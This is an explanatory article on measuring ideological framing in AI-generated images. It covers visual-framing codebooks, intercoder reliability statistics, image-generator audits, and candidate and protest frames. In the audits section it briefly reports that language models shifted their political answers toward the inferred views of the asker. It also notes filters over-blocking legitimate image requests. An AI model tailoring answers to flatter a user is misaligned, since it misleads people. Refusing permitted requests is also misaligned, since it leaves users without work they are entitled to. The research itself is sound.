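# Measuring ideological framing in AI-generated images using visual communication methods

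## What visual framing is and how pictures are coded

Visual framing is the selection and arrangement of what a picture shows so that one reading of an issue stands out. It becomes ideological when it favours one side of a political dispute, or one view of who rightly holds power. Researchers in visual communication have measured visual framing in news photographs for decades. They write rules for describing pictures, have several people apply the rules separately, and count the results. They now use the same method on text-to-image generators, AI systems that make a picture from a written request, or prompt.

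Imagine two photographs of one rally, taken in the same minute. One photographer crouches by the stage, tilts the camera upward and fills the shot with people packed shoulder to shoulder under national flags. A colleague on a nearby roof points a long lens down at the edge of the square, where a few dozen people stand apart on bare paving, facing a line of police. Neither has staged or altered anything. A coder, meaning a person who describes pictures according to written rules, might record them like this:

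| Variable | From the stage | From the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle | low | high |
| Crowd density | dense, no ground visible | scattered, ground visible |
| Police | absent | present |
| National flags | present | absent |
| Role of the crowd | citizens with a cause | problem of public order |

A coder can record angle, density, police and flags at a glance. Coding the role of the crowd takes judgement, and two careful coders could disagree on it. A researcher also can't learn much about the politics of a newspaper or a generator from one pair of pictures. That requires evidence of a skew, which is a systematic difference in the coded features between the two sides of a political question, or from a stated baseline such as news photographs. For example, there is a skew if left-wing rallies are repeatedly shown from the stage and right-wing rallies from the roof.

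### Frames in words and in pictures

Most of this research starts from a definition of framing in text. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was American news during the cold war, which identified civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and recommended support for the other side. A frame may do only one or two of these things. What it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman noted that American coverage before the 1991 war with Iraq presented the options as war now or sanctions with war probably later, and hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait.

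Framing does not require a false statement. Entman described an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters said a programme would save 200 of them, 72 percent of subjects chose it over a gamble. When they said 400 people would die under the same programme, 22 percent chose it. The two rally photographs differ in the same way.

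A sentence can state that a factory closed because of a tax, but a picture has no equivalent of "because", "not" or "if". The communication scholars Messaris and Abraham pointed out in 2001 that, without a syntax for stating causes, a picture can only put things side by side and leave the viewer to connect them. They also observed that photographs look like evidence. *Visual Framing in the AI Era* (El Damanhoury, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the view that pictures seem closer to the truth than text does and so serve as ready proof. The viewer of the roof photograph may conclude that the crowd is dangerous and feel that the photograph has proved it, even though nobody has made that claim. A generated picture can have the same effect, although no camera was present. Generators synthesise images from patterns in their training data, as Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026) explain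 in a codebook for such images, and the result can be photorealistic.

Dan (2018) argues in *Integrative Framing Analysis* that a picture can fulfil all four of Entman's framing functions, mainly through what it depicts and less obviously through camera angle, camera distance and the body language of the people in it. This is reasonable for a moral judgement, which a scowl and a high angle can suggest on their own. It is harder to accept for a remedy, because a picture usually needs a placard, a caption or a viewer who already knows the dispute to suggest one.

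Pictures and words work by different means, so they can diverge within one message. In *A Methodological Approach for Integrative Framing Analysis of Television News* (2018), Dan describes reports on the Islamic State that called the group dangerous while showing clips from its own propaganda, in which cheerful young men wave flags from tanks. She also reviews a study of Dutch television during the 2006 election, in which the frames in the words and pictures matched between 19 and 59.5 percent of the time, with the highest rate for human-interest stories. In the first twelve hours of CNN's coverage of the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, the words and pictures carried the same frame. Dan suspects that the topic explains the difference, and that words and pictures align more in coverage of wars and crises. The television research suggests that finding out whether an AI system's pictures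 lean the same way as its text requires measuring the two separately.

Entman also cautioned that a frame a researcher finds in a message may have no influence on the audience, because salience depends on the beliefs people already hold. He warned against simply totaling positive and negative elements too, since this gives a tiny flag in the background the same weight as a face that fills the picture.

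### Four levels of description

In 2011 Rodriguez and Dimitrova surveyed the methods of earlier studies and sorted them into four levels of visual framing. According to El Damanhoury and colleagues, the scheme is now among the most cited works in the field.

The denotative level covers the people, objects, and setting a picture shows, and any text that identifies them. One yes-or-no variable at this level is whether police appear.

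At the stylistic level, the coder records how the picture shows its subject. The usual variables are camera angle, apparent distance from the viewer, posture, eye contact and facial expression. The coder marks camera angle as low, eye level or high. By convention, a low angle makes the subject look more powerful and a high angle makes it look less so. There are exceptions. A high shot of a square with a hundred thousand people in it makes the crowd look powerful, so the coder records angle and density separately.

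The connotative level concerns symbols, which are things in the picture that stand for an idea. A typical variable is "national flag present." Presence is easy to code, but meaning depends on the setting, since the same flag can signal loyalty to the government at one rally and defiance of it at another. A good codebook, the written rules for categorizing pictures, therefore has separate entries for the object and its meaning.

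At the ideological level, coders judge whose interests the picture serves, drawing on all the lower levels. The last row of the rally table is one attempt to turn this judgment into a variable. It records whether the picture presents the crowd as citizens with a cause, as a threat to public order, or as neither. Codebooks for particular subjects use more specific categories, such as statesman and populist for portraits of candidates, or conflict and solidarity for protests.

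Some researchers avoid coding the ideological level directly. They code angles, faces and symbols, compare the two political sides, and then interpret the difference. Coders agree more often this way because they do not have to decide whose interests a picture serves. However, the step from "more high angles" to "less favourable" then rests on the researcher's theory, which no coder has checked. Asking coders for an overall reading lets others test that judgement, but the coders may not agree. For a political question, it is safer to use both methods and report whether the results support the same conclusion.

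### From pictures to data

Content analysis turns pictures into countable data, and its steps are the same for pictures from newspapers and from generators. The researcher first chooses the unit of analysis, which gets one row in the data. The unit may be the whole picture or each person in it. Döring and colleagues allow for either, with coders describing one focal person or numbering everyone and describing each in turn. With generators, the unit may also have to be the response to a prompt, so that refusals get a row too.

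The next step is to write the codebook. Its categories must be mutually exclusive and together cover every picture, which usually requires a "not codable" option for cases such as a face turned away or a blurred banner. The codebook also includes rules for borderline cases. For example, defining a "dense crowd" as one with "no ground visible between people in the nearest third of the picture" prevents most disagreement between coders about the term.

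Coders practise on pictures outside the sample, compare their answers and help revise the codebook. El Damanhoury and colleagues, for example, had three coders build and revise categories on one issue of an extremist magazine until agreement passed 0.80 on every variable. Coders must stop discussing their answers before the actual reliability test. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, insists that they work independently, using only identical written instructions. If they settle doubtful cases by consensus, agreement goes up, but it no longer shows that new coders with the same codebook would produce the same data.

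For that test, at least two coders describe the same subset of pictures. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require that the subset be a random sample, or close to one, and that its units be independent. Independence is harder to achieve with generated pictures because those from the same prompt tend to resemble one another. A sample that includes all four pictures from one prompt therefore holds less information than its size suggests. The size of the subset varies a good deal between studies. Döring and colleagues double-coded 60 images in a study of 600. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), the researchers checked 390 in a study of about 2,400 pictures from recent OpenAI and Google generators.

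High agreement between coders shows that the instructions work, but not that the categories measure what the researcher says they measure. For example, two coders who support the same political party may immediately agree on which crowd looks threatening. Krippendorff warns against recruiting coders who are close acquaintances or have a stake in the result. He adds that two coders may be too few when the people who will use the findings are diverse.

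### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of intercoder reliability is the share of pictures on which the coders agree. It misleads, since two people who tick boxes at random will also agree some of the time, and they will agree very often when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

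kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each coder uses each category. Suppose two coders look at 100 pictures, and each finds a flag in 50. By chance, both would say "flag" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pictures and "no flag" for another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.50. If they agree on 90 pictures, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

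If the flag is rare and each coder finds it in only 10 pictures, chance agreement becomes 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. The coders again agree on 90 pictures, but kappa is now (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through the rare-feature case with the two categories swapped, which changes none of the coefficients. They treat the drop in kappa as a paradox and recommend other measures that fall less. One alternative they tested, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 where kappa gives 0.44. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 whenever one category takes more than about 60 percent of the cases. A third case, also from Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, shows the weakness of that advice. Each coder finds the flag in five pictures, but the two coders never find it in the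 same picture.

| 100 pictures, two coders | Common feature | Rare feature | Never the same picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both record it | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Only one records it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither records it | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One coder's finds that the other shares | 90% | 50% | 0% |

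In the last column the coders did not agree on a single flag, yet AC1 is 0.89 because it counts their agreement on the 90 pictures in which neither saw one. That may be fair if the finding is that flags are absent. Studies of political symbols are usually interested in their presence, however, and there kappa's low value is a useful warning. The bottom row is the simplest in the table and the most useful to report beside any coefficient. It also follows that coefficients from different studies can't be compared directly. Döring and colleagues report AC1 values between 0.86 and 1.00 for their codebook, but the corresponding kappas for the rarer features could be much lower.

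Kappa takes each coder's habits as given, so it can be higher when two coders' habits differ, a fault that Hayes and Krippendorff stress. Shankar and Bangdiwala give an example with 60 percent agreement. Kappa is 0.17 when each coder finds a feature in 60 of 100 pictures, but it rises to 0.26 when one finds it in 60 and the other in only 30, even though the coders then disagree systematically.

Krippendorff's alpha avoids this by pooling all the coders' answers before estimating chance disagreement. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), and it works with any number of coders and with missing data. It penalizes rare features no less heavily, and its values for the three columns above are 0.80, 0.45 and −0.05.

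Alpha can also account for how far apart two answers are. In Hayes and Krippendorff's demonstration, five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a candidate, on a four-step scale from sure loser to likely winner. Most disagreements were by a single step. Alpha was 0.76 when calculated using the order of the steps and 0.48 when calculated as if they were unrelated labels. Camera angle and crowd size can also be ordered, so the choice of whether to use that order matters for pictures too.

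*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) sets out Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha. Data are reliable at 0.80 or above. Values from 0.67 up to 0.80 permit tentative conclusions, which in practice means exploratory work, and anything lower is too weak to build on. A result near a threshold needs its margin of error. The 0.76 above has a 95 percent interval from 0.71 to 0.81, and Hayes and Krippendorff estimate a probability of about 95 percent that the true value is below 0.80. The margin is often wide for pictures because the sample may contain few examples of a feature. If a feature occurs in a tenth of images, 60 double-coded images would contain about six examples. Coding errors also distort the measured difference between two political sides, but researchers can correct for them if they know the error rates.

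### How a generator makes a picture

Most text-to-image generators of recent years have been diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to captioned pictures and adjust the model until it predicts that noise well from the noisy picture and its caption. To generate a picture, a component called a text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers. Guided by those numbers, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. Since the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time. Some newer systems build the picture piece by piece inside a larger model that also handles text, and this process also involves randomness.

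A prompt such as "a rally for lower taxes" leaves almost everything about the picture unspecified, including the camera angle, the size of the crowd, the faces and the police. The generator fills in these details with what is probable given its training, and skew can first enter at this step. If press photographs with "protest" in the caption mostly show clashes, the generator will tend to draw clashes. The captions matter as much as the pictures because training on them links words to scenes. A generator can also exaggerate what it has learned. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of fairness audits, lists "amplification bias", in which proportions in the output move away from those in the training data.

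After the main training, developers tune the model further, for instance to produce pictures that human raters prefer. A preference for attractive, well-lit, smiling people isn't partisan, but it can change how the model depicts poverty or a strike.

A system may also rewrite the user's prompt, changing or expanding it before making the picture. In many products a language model does this, turning five words into a paragraph that specifies the camera, the light and the people. Any slant in the language model's text can pass into the picture, and the user may never see the rewriting happen. The clearest sign of rewriting in published tests concerns gender. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that two Stable Diffusion models favoured men while OpenAI's DALL-E favoured women so strongly that its data scientists were all female.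 They noticed during the test that OpenAI was altering their prompts and suggested this as a possible explanation. It is plausible, but to establish it they would have had to run the same model with rewriting switched off.

Refusals are the last place where skew can arise. When a filter blocks a request, the user gets a message instead of a picture. Döring and colleagues call this over-blocking when the request is legitimate, such as one for an image for a campaign against child marriage. If a filter blocks one party's slogans more often than the other's, the pictures it lets through are already a selection, and counting only their features would miss the largest difference.

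### Audits

An audit sends planned prompts to a system and measures patterns in its output. Political audits often use mirrored prompts, which differ only in the side they name, such as "a rally for stricter border controls" and "a rally for looser border controls." Because chance affects each picture, auditors have to run every prompt many times.

An audit also needs a baseline. With mirrored prompts, each side serves as the baseline for the other. This reveals unequal treatment but doesn't show which set of images is distorted, and real rallies may differ too. Other studies compare with an outside source. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) compared pictures from the generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1 with Google image search results on 160 topics, including ideologies, using 24,000 images in all. A search engine has its own biases, so matching its results doesn't prove balance.

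Small changes in a request can affect how biased the resulting pictures are. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, the same generators produced more biased pictures when asked for a storyboard or a comic than when asked for a photograph, and more for the Korean dataset than for the English one. Who seems to be asking can also matter. Hammad and Sowah observed that Meta's generator Emu used information about the user when they accessed it through WhatsApp. This effect is better documented for text. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six language models all leaned left on three standard instruments when the prompt didn't indicate who was asking. Their answers shifted to the right when the prompt identified the asker as a conservative Republican, and the models that leaned furthest left by default shifted most. An audit's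 result therefore applies to a particular system, date, wording and account, and a different user may get output with a different lean.

### Political skew and demographic stereotype

Most audits of image generators so far have looked for stereotypes about demographic groups. Döring and colleagues distinguish representational bias, where some groups appear too often or too rarely (the doctor is nearly always a White man), from presentational bias, where the problem is how a group looks when it does appear (women at home, slim and smiling). Ideological skew is different, because pictures of two rallies could show the same mix of ages, sexes and skin colours while one crowd shouts under a dark sky and the other sings in the sun.

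The two overlap when a group is the subject of a political argument. A generator that draws "a person on welfare" as a member of one ethnic minority repeats a stereotype. In a country where welfare is in dispute, the image also defines the problem and hints at whom to blame, which are two of Entman's four functions. The same overlap occurs with roles. The fairness survey describes a "composition bias", in which certain people systematically appear in certain positions in scenes with several figures. If the person giving orders always belongs to one group and the person taking them to another, the picture implies a view of who rightly holds power.

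Correcting for stereotypes can become political too. Döring and colleagues point out that showing a varied set of surgeons may seem fairer and may encourage more people to enter the profession, while critics can object that it hides how unequal the profession still is. Left and right disagree about whether a generator should show society as it is or as it might be, so a coder cannot settle the question by measurement. A codebook can use one set of variables to record who appears and another to record how the picture portrays them, so that a reader who rejects the researcher's idea of fairness can still use the counts.

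## Photographs of election candidates: coding statesmen, populists and losers

The best-known codebook for pictures of politicians comes from *Image Bite Politics* (2009), by the communication researchers Maria Elizabeth Grabe and Erik Bucy. They found three character frames in television coverage of American presidential campaigns from 1992 to 2004. The ideal candidate looks fit for office, either as a statesman or as someone who cares about others. The populist campaigner looks close to the people, either because crowds love him or because he seems ordinary. The sure loser faces small or hostile audiences and blunders on camera.

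The ideal candidate and populist frames are both flattering, and only the loser frame is plainly unfavourable. *Visual Self-Presentation Strategies of Political Candidates on Social Media Platforms* (Steffan, 2020) reports Grabe and Bucy's finding that television more often showed Republicans as ideal candidates and Democrats as populists. This difference does not obviously favour either party. A study that leaves out the loser frame can show that two candidates look different, but it cannot easily show that the pictures favour one of them.

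### From indicators to a score

Coders mark each feature on a list of concrete features as present or absent, rather than choosing a frame directly. A photograph might show a candidate in a dark suit and tie in a packed sports hall, with a national flag behind him and a campaign banner overhead. Hundreds of people are clapping, and he is bending down to hug a small boy in the front row.

| Frame and trait | Indicators | This photograph |
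|---|---|---|
| Ideal candidate: statesmanship | elected officials, patriotic symbols, symbols of progress, identifiable entourage, campaign paraphernalia, political hoopla (such as balloons), formal attire | 3 of 7 |
| Ideal candidate: compassion | children, family, admiring women, religious symbols, friendly gestures, interaction with individuals, physical embraces | 3 of 7 |
| Populist campaigner: mass appeal | celebrities, large audience, approving audience, interaction with crowds | 2 of 4 |
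| Populist campaigner: ordinariness | informal attire, casual dress, athletic clothing, ordinary people, physical activity | 1 of 5 |
| Sure loser | few and scattered supporters, empty chairs, disapproving audience, defiant gestures, campaign missteps | none |

A frame's score is the sum of its indicators, so this picture gets 6 for the ideal candidate and 3 for the populist campaigner. Because the first frame has 14 indicators and the second has nine, the scores are easier to compare as shares, which are 43 and 33 percent here.

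Three of the six points come from the hug, because the coder ticks children, interaction with individuals and physical embraces. A barely visible flag would count as much as the boy, which is the kind of totalling Entman warned against. If the photographer had stepped back and included two rows of empty chairs, a photograph of the same moment would have kept all six points and gained a loser cue.

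### Faces and gestures

The list above has no entry for a smile or a scowl. The same researchers had coded those in an earlier study, *"Happy Warriors" Revisited* (Bucy and Grabe, 2008), which covered 178 network newscasts from the same four elections. Its categories came from research on how primates and people compete for rank. A reassuring face has raised eyebrows, visible upper teeth and eye contact that soon breaks off. A threatening face has lowered brows, a fixed stare and a mouth that shows the lower teeth or none. A fearful face has a furrowed brow and eyes that turn away. The coders also counted defiant gestures, such as a raised fist or a pointing finger, and friendly ones, such as a wave or a thumbs up. A reliability check on a fifth of the sample gave a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83.

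Candidates who were behind in the polls made defiant gestures in an average of 0.41 shots per news story, compared with 0.25 for front-runners. The difference in threatening or fearful faces, 0.95 compared with 0.79, was not statistically significant, and friendly gestures were about equally common. The broadcasts alone don't show whether losing candidates make more defiant gestures or editors prefer the shots in which they do.

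Smiles also need to be judged against what is normal in the candidate's country. The Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai found that leaders smile more broadly in official photographs where the national culture values excitement, and more reservedly where it values calm (Stanford News, *Culture shapes how leaders smile*, 2016). The occasion matters too. Jayeon Lee's *Presidents' visual presentations in their official photos* (2016) compared 202 White House pictures of Barack Obama with 265 official pictures of the South Korean president Lee Myung-bak. The Korean president had a big smile in 32.8 percent of his pictures and Obama in 19.3 percent, which a simple contrast between American excitement and Korean calm would not predict. Most of the Korean pictures came from official events, many of them meetings with foreign leaders, where presidents are expected to smile.

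### What coders find in real campaigns

Steffan applied the 23 indicators of the two flattering frames to 2,272 posts on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. The posts came from the accounts of the two leading candidates in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States, and covered the last four weeks of each campaign. Steffan dropped the loser frame, since candidates are unlikely to post unflattering pictures of themselves.

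Four coders coded the posts, and the reliability test used a random subset of 227. Alpha ranged from 0.78 for admiring women to 0.96 for athletic clothing, and 19 of the 23 indicators reached 0.80. The 0.96 is less informative than it seems, because Steffan's figures imply that only about eight posts in the whole sample showed athletic clothing, so a random 227 would contain about one.

The average post scored 2.62 for the ideal candidate and 1.37 for the populist campaigner, or 19 and 15 percent of the possible points. Steffan concludes that candidates prefer to present themselves as the ideal candidate. But this result depends heavily on clothing. Formal attire appears in 76 percent of the posts, far more than any other indicator. Without the four clothing indicators, the published averages give 14 percent for the ideal candidate and 19 percent for the populist, which reverses the order.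 Most politicians wear a suit to work, so it is debatable how much can be inferred from a suit about how they want to be seen.

Donald Trump scored higher on the ideal candidate frame than Hillary Clinton, largely because of flags and campaign materials, and Marine Le Pen scored higher on statesmanship than Emmanuel Macron. Journalists and scholars often call Trump a populist, and Steffan counts Le Pen as one too. "Populist campaigner" therefore describes a style of picture rather than a politician's programme.

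The link between the frames and left-right ideology is less clear. In Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, a centre-left challenger (Justin Trudeau, Martin Schulz and Jeremy Corbyn) scored higher on the populist frame than the conservative head of government. In the other four countries, the two candidates did not differ significantly on it. Steffan found no significant effect of ideology or of holding office, but 14 candidates are too few to rule out a moderate one. The two effects are also hard to separate in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, where the conservative was also the incumbent. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff, 2026) summarises Steffan's later study of the 2021 German election, which found the conservative Armin Laschet mostly in the ideal frame and the Green Annalena Baerbock closer to the populist one, while Olaf Scholz, the Social Democrat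 who won, mixed the two.

*Multinational and Multimodal Character Framing of Political Candidates in Online News* (Steffan, Grabe and Famulari, 2024) extends the codebook from pictures to text and speech. Coders looked for statesmanship, compassion, mass appeal, ordinariness and losing in 2,688 online news stories from Germany, Poland and the United States, which contained 6,560 appearances by seven candidates. The study presents evidence that the extended codebook measures these five traits reliably in all three countries. American outlets were the most consistent, emphasising the winner's statesmanship, compassion and ordinariness and applying the loser frame to the candidate who lost.

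Election results complicate the use of news photographs as a baseline. American news pictures of a presidential candidate may be less favorable just because the candidate lost. A generator trained on such pictures could reproduce this difference even if it had no ideological bias. Comparing several elections with different winners would help separate the effect of losing from ideological bias.

There is some evidence that loser cues affect viewers. In *Framing Political Scandals*, von Sikorski and Knoll (2019) gave 169 Austrian students an article about a corruption scandal involving a fictional member of the European Parliament. A photograph showing him isolated made them judge him more harshly, which in turn lowered their willingness to vote for him. The photograph had this effect only when the text did not also describe him as isolated, and that description had no effect on its own. The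 other students saw no photograph, so part of the effect may come from adding any picture of him to the story. The sample was young and 86 percent female.

### Camera angle and distance

Researchers often include camera angle and shot distance among their indicators. By convention, a low angle suggests power, eye level suggests equality with the viewer, and a close-up suggests intimacy. Steffan associates the high angle with weakness, while Jayeon Lee associates it with humility and modesty. Humility reflects well on a candidate who wants to seem like one of the people.

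In *The visual framing strategies of Greek party leaders during national elections (2015-2023)*, Christoforidou tested whether camera work was associated with the frames in 1,619 photographs that three Greek party leaders posted on Facebook and Instagram during the two election campaigns of 2023. The populist frame appeared in 1,179 photographs and the ideal candidate frame in 990, so at least 550 contained both.

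Steffan had expected populist pictures to use more eye-level shots. In the Greek sample, the populist frame was not significantly associated with angle or distance. The ideal candidate frame was significantly associated with both, but the association with angle ran in a direction that Christoforidou calls theoretically unexpected. Both associations are weak. In a sample of this size, their chi-square values of 41.87 and 15.55 correspond to Cramér's V values of 0.16 and 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

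The venue is one possible explanation. A photographer below a stage has to point the camera up whatever the candidate is doing, while someone taking a selfie with pensioners holds the phone at eye level or slightly above. If the venue is the reason, the angle mostly reflects where people were standing. The Greek data can't confirm this. They also don't show how voters interpret a low angle, and testing that would require an experiment that changes only the angle.

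Jayeon Lee reports what looks like an even stronger exception, but the figure behind it is probably a mistake. White House photographers, who had good reason to make Obama look powerful, reportedly took 42.8 percent of his pictures from above his eye level, more than from any other height. For both presidents, however, the percentages for camera height match those for which side of the face is visible, within rounding, if one adds front and back views together. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is more likely that one variable overwrote the other in the data.

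Her figures for distance don't have this problem. Full-body shots made up 45 percent of Obama's pictures and 47.9 percent of the Korean president's, and the shares for other distances were similarly close. Yet the Korean pictures concentrated on statesmanship, while the American ones also showed a family man and a leader among ordinary citizens. Two offices can evidently present very different characters using similar distances, so it makes sense to report angle and distance as separate variables and leave them out of the frame score.

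### Using the indicators on generated pictures

Many of the indicators apply unchanged to AI-generated images, because a suit, a flag, a raised fist or an empty chair is visible however the picture was made. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) coded smiling, sideways head tilt and facial prominence in pictures of competent and warm people that Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion generated. Facial expressions carry over especially well because Bucy and Grabe defined them by what is visible, without assuming what the candidate felt.

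*Gendered News Coverage at the Apex of Political Leadership* (2025) includes an online experiment that used AI-generated pictures of men and women as candidates to validate an existing codebook for character frames. An advantage of invented candidates is that participants have no prior opinions of them.

Indicators that depend on who someone is carry over poorly to AI-generated images. In a news photograph, a coder can look up whether the man beside the candidate is an elected official. If a generator surrounds the candidate with invented people in dark suits, the coder can record "people in formal dress nearby" but has no basis for recording "elected officials", "celebrities" or "identifiable entourage". Family is a borderline case, because a woman and two children beside the candidate suggest a family even if they don't resemble his real relatives.

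The same distinction affects automatic coding. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Instagram stories from the 2021 German campaign. Its F1 score was 0.89 for recognising the leading candidates and 0.86 for counting people, where 1 means that a model finds every case and makes no false identifications. Counting should work much the same on generated crowds. Recognition failures are harder to interpret, because the coding model could have made a mistake or the generator could have drawn a poor likeness.

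Crowd size is still easy to code in generated images, but it means something different. A news photograph of a half-empty hall reflects the actual turnout and the choices of a photographer and an editor. A researcher can compare it with other photographs from that evening to judge whether those choices were fair. A generated hall had no turnout, so the researcher can only compare the image with the same system's images of the other candidate. Similarly, a news photograph of a candidate stumbling records a real event, but a generated one is invented, so the codebook should describe it as "person shown stumbling".

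Coders also need a new definition of "candid" for generated images. Jayeon Lee argues that Obama's pictures built trust because he seemed not to notice the camera. A generated picture involves no camera that its subject could fail to notice, so a coder can only record whether the person looks towards the viewer.

Differences between candidates are easier to attribute in generated images than in news photographs. With news photographs, a researcher can't tell how much of a difference comes from the candidates' behaviour and how much from the selection of shots. Generated images don't record candidates' behaviour, so with mirrored prompts and enough repetitions, the difference must come from the system and what it learned. This works only for features that the prompt leaves open. If the prompt asks for a candidate in front of a cheering crowd, the large audience and the approving audience show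 only that the generator followed the request, and they should not count towards the frame score. In audits that prompt for named candidates, the name may also lead the generator to reproduce a suit, flag or gesture familiar from press photographs.

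## Photographs of protests: conflict, solidarity and crowd size

Protest photographs usually centre on a crowd, and a coder can't name most of the people in it, so researchers look at what the crowd is doing, who stands opposite it and how large it seems. They often sort the pictures into two frames, one unfavourable to the protesters and one favourable. This makes protest photographs a more direct test of whether pictures are slanted than portraits of candidates, because most of the standard frames for candidates are flattering.

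### Two frames and their effect on viewers

The unfavourable frame is the protest paradigm, a long-standing habit of mainstream news coverage. According to Kim and Chen (2026) in *Visual framing at scale*, journalists who follow it typically leave out the reasons for a protest, play down its size, stress violence and clashes with the police, make the protesters look strange and rely on officials for information. Earlier researchers divided the paradigm into a riot frame (chaos and lawlessness), a confrontation frame (protesters against the authorities) and a spectacle frame (drama and sensation). All three appear more often in mainstream coverage than a debate frame, which sets out the competing arguments.

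Only some of these devices work in a photograph. It cannot include quotes from sources, and it cannot show the reasons for a protest except through the occasional placard. Photographers and editors convey the paradigm through the scenes they choose, such as a line of riot police, a scuffle or someone holding a weapon.

The solidarity frame shows protesters as united and peaceful. Typical pictures show people marching with linked arms, carrying a banner together or standing quietly in large numbers. The frame draws on the WUNC model, which holds that a movement looks legitimate when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

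Kim and Chen summarise two studies of how the frames affect viewers. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that pictures of Black Lives Matter protests emphasising solidarity led viewers to think better of the protesters, and to be more willing to get involved, than pictures emphasising conflict did. This shows that the choice of frame matters, but not which frame changed viewers' attitudes. Geise and colleagues (2023) come closer to separating the two effects. They found that pictures of conflict between protesters and authorities increased negative emotions, while pictures of solidarity without any police interaction produced positive ones. However, these emotions don't establish viewers' political judgements, since a viewer can feel uneasy about a clash and still blame the police for it.

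### What makes a protest look violent

Won, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo (2017) gathered 11,659 protest pictures from Twitter and web searches for *Protest Activity Detection and Perceived Violence Estimation from Social Media Images*. They paid online workers to record ten yes-or-no features of each picture, including whether it showed police or troops, fire or smoke, signs, or flags, and whether it showed more than about 20 or more than about 100 people.

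To measure violence, the researchers showed workers two pictures at a time and asked which looked more violent. Each picture appeared in ten pairs. The researchers then converted the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each picture a strength and assumes that picture A beats picture B with probability a / (a + b), where a and b are their strengths. They fitted the model by finding the strengths that best matched the workers' choices. When they split the workers into two random groups, the groups' violence scores correlated at 0.72.

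Pictures with fire or smoke scored higher for violence (a correlation of 0.57), and so did pictures with police or troops (0.37). Pictures with protest signs scored lower (−0.48). The police correlation is relevant to the protest paradigm because it suggests that officers make a scene look more violent to ordinary viewers. But some of that correlation must come from real clashes, since police are more likely to appear in pictures of them.

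Pictures also scored somewhat higher for violence when the software classed faces in them as Black (0.19), and somewhat lower when it classed faces as White (−0.17). Won and colleagues can't tell whether the raters were biased or the events differed. A text-to-image generator could help separate these explanations, since a researcher can request the same scene with people of different races.

The researchers then trained a neural network on the ratings, and its violence scores correlated at 0.90 with the human ones on new pictures. It had trouble with symbolic gestures such as the "die-in", in which protesters lie on the ground as if dead. The network may have treated these protesters as really wounded, while a coder who knows the gesture would see a peaceful protest.

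They also compared pictures with the accompanying text in more than 22,000 tweets about Black Lives Matter and the Women's March. The correlation between how positive the text was and how violent the picture looked was only −0.08. The true link may be stronger, because tweets are short and software that scores sentiment handles sarcasm poorly, but the tone of a political message's text still seems to be a poor guide to its picture.

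### Kim and Chen's three stages

Kim and Chen advise against asking a vision-language model directly whether a picture shows the protest paradigm or solidarity, because nobody could tell which features the answer was based on. The model might, for example, apply the paradigm label to every picture with a police officer in it. In their method, the model answers only narrow questions about what is visible, and a simple statistical formula combines the answers to determine the frame.

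They built the formula on 245 news photographs of Black Lives Matter protests, found through GDELT, a global news-monitoring database. The photographs came from 16 American outlets across the political spectrum and dated from January 2017 to August 2024.

In the first stage, feature extraction, OpenAI's GPT-4o recorded whether each picture showed police, protesters, contestation between the two, a weapon (and who held it), an act of solidarity or masked officials. OpenCV, a standard image-processing library, measured colour contrast and saturation (how vivid the colours are). Kim and Chen preferred OpenCV for this because it calculates these values directly from the pixels and gives the same result every time.

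To check GPT-4o's coding, two people coded 40 of the pictures and settled their disagreements by discussion. The model coded the same pictures 20 times, and Kim and Chen compared its most frequent answer for each picture with the human coders' answer. Cohen's kappa was 1.00 for police and for protesters, between 0.83 and 0.88 for weapons, solidarity actions and masked officials, and 0.75 for contestation. These results are good, but the sample is small, so the estimates are uncertain. If half the pictures showed contestation, a kappa of 0.75 would mean the model and the human coders disagreed on five, and the 95 percent confidence interval would be roughly 0.55 to 0.95.

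Krippendorff's alpha between the model's 20 runs ranged from 0.77 for solidarity actions and masked officials to 0.90 for police. For solidarity actions, the majority answer agreed well with the human coders (0.88), so voting probably removed some random errors, and a researcher who ran the model only once might get lower agreement. For contestation, the runs agreed more with each other (0.85) than the majority answer did with the human coders (0.75), and voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

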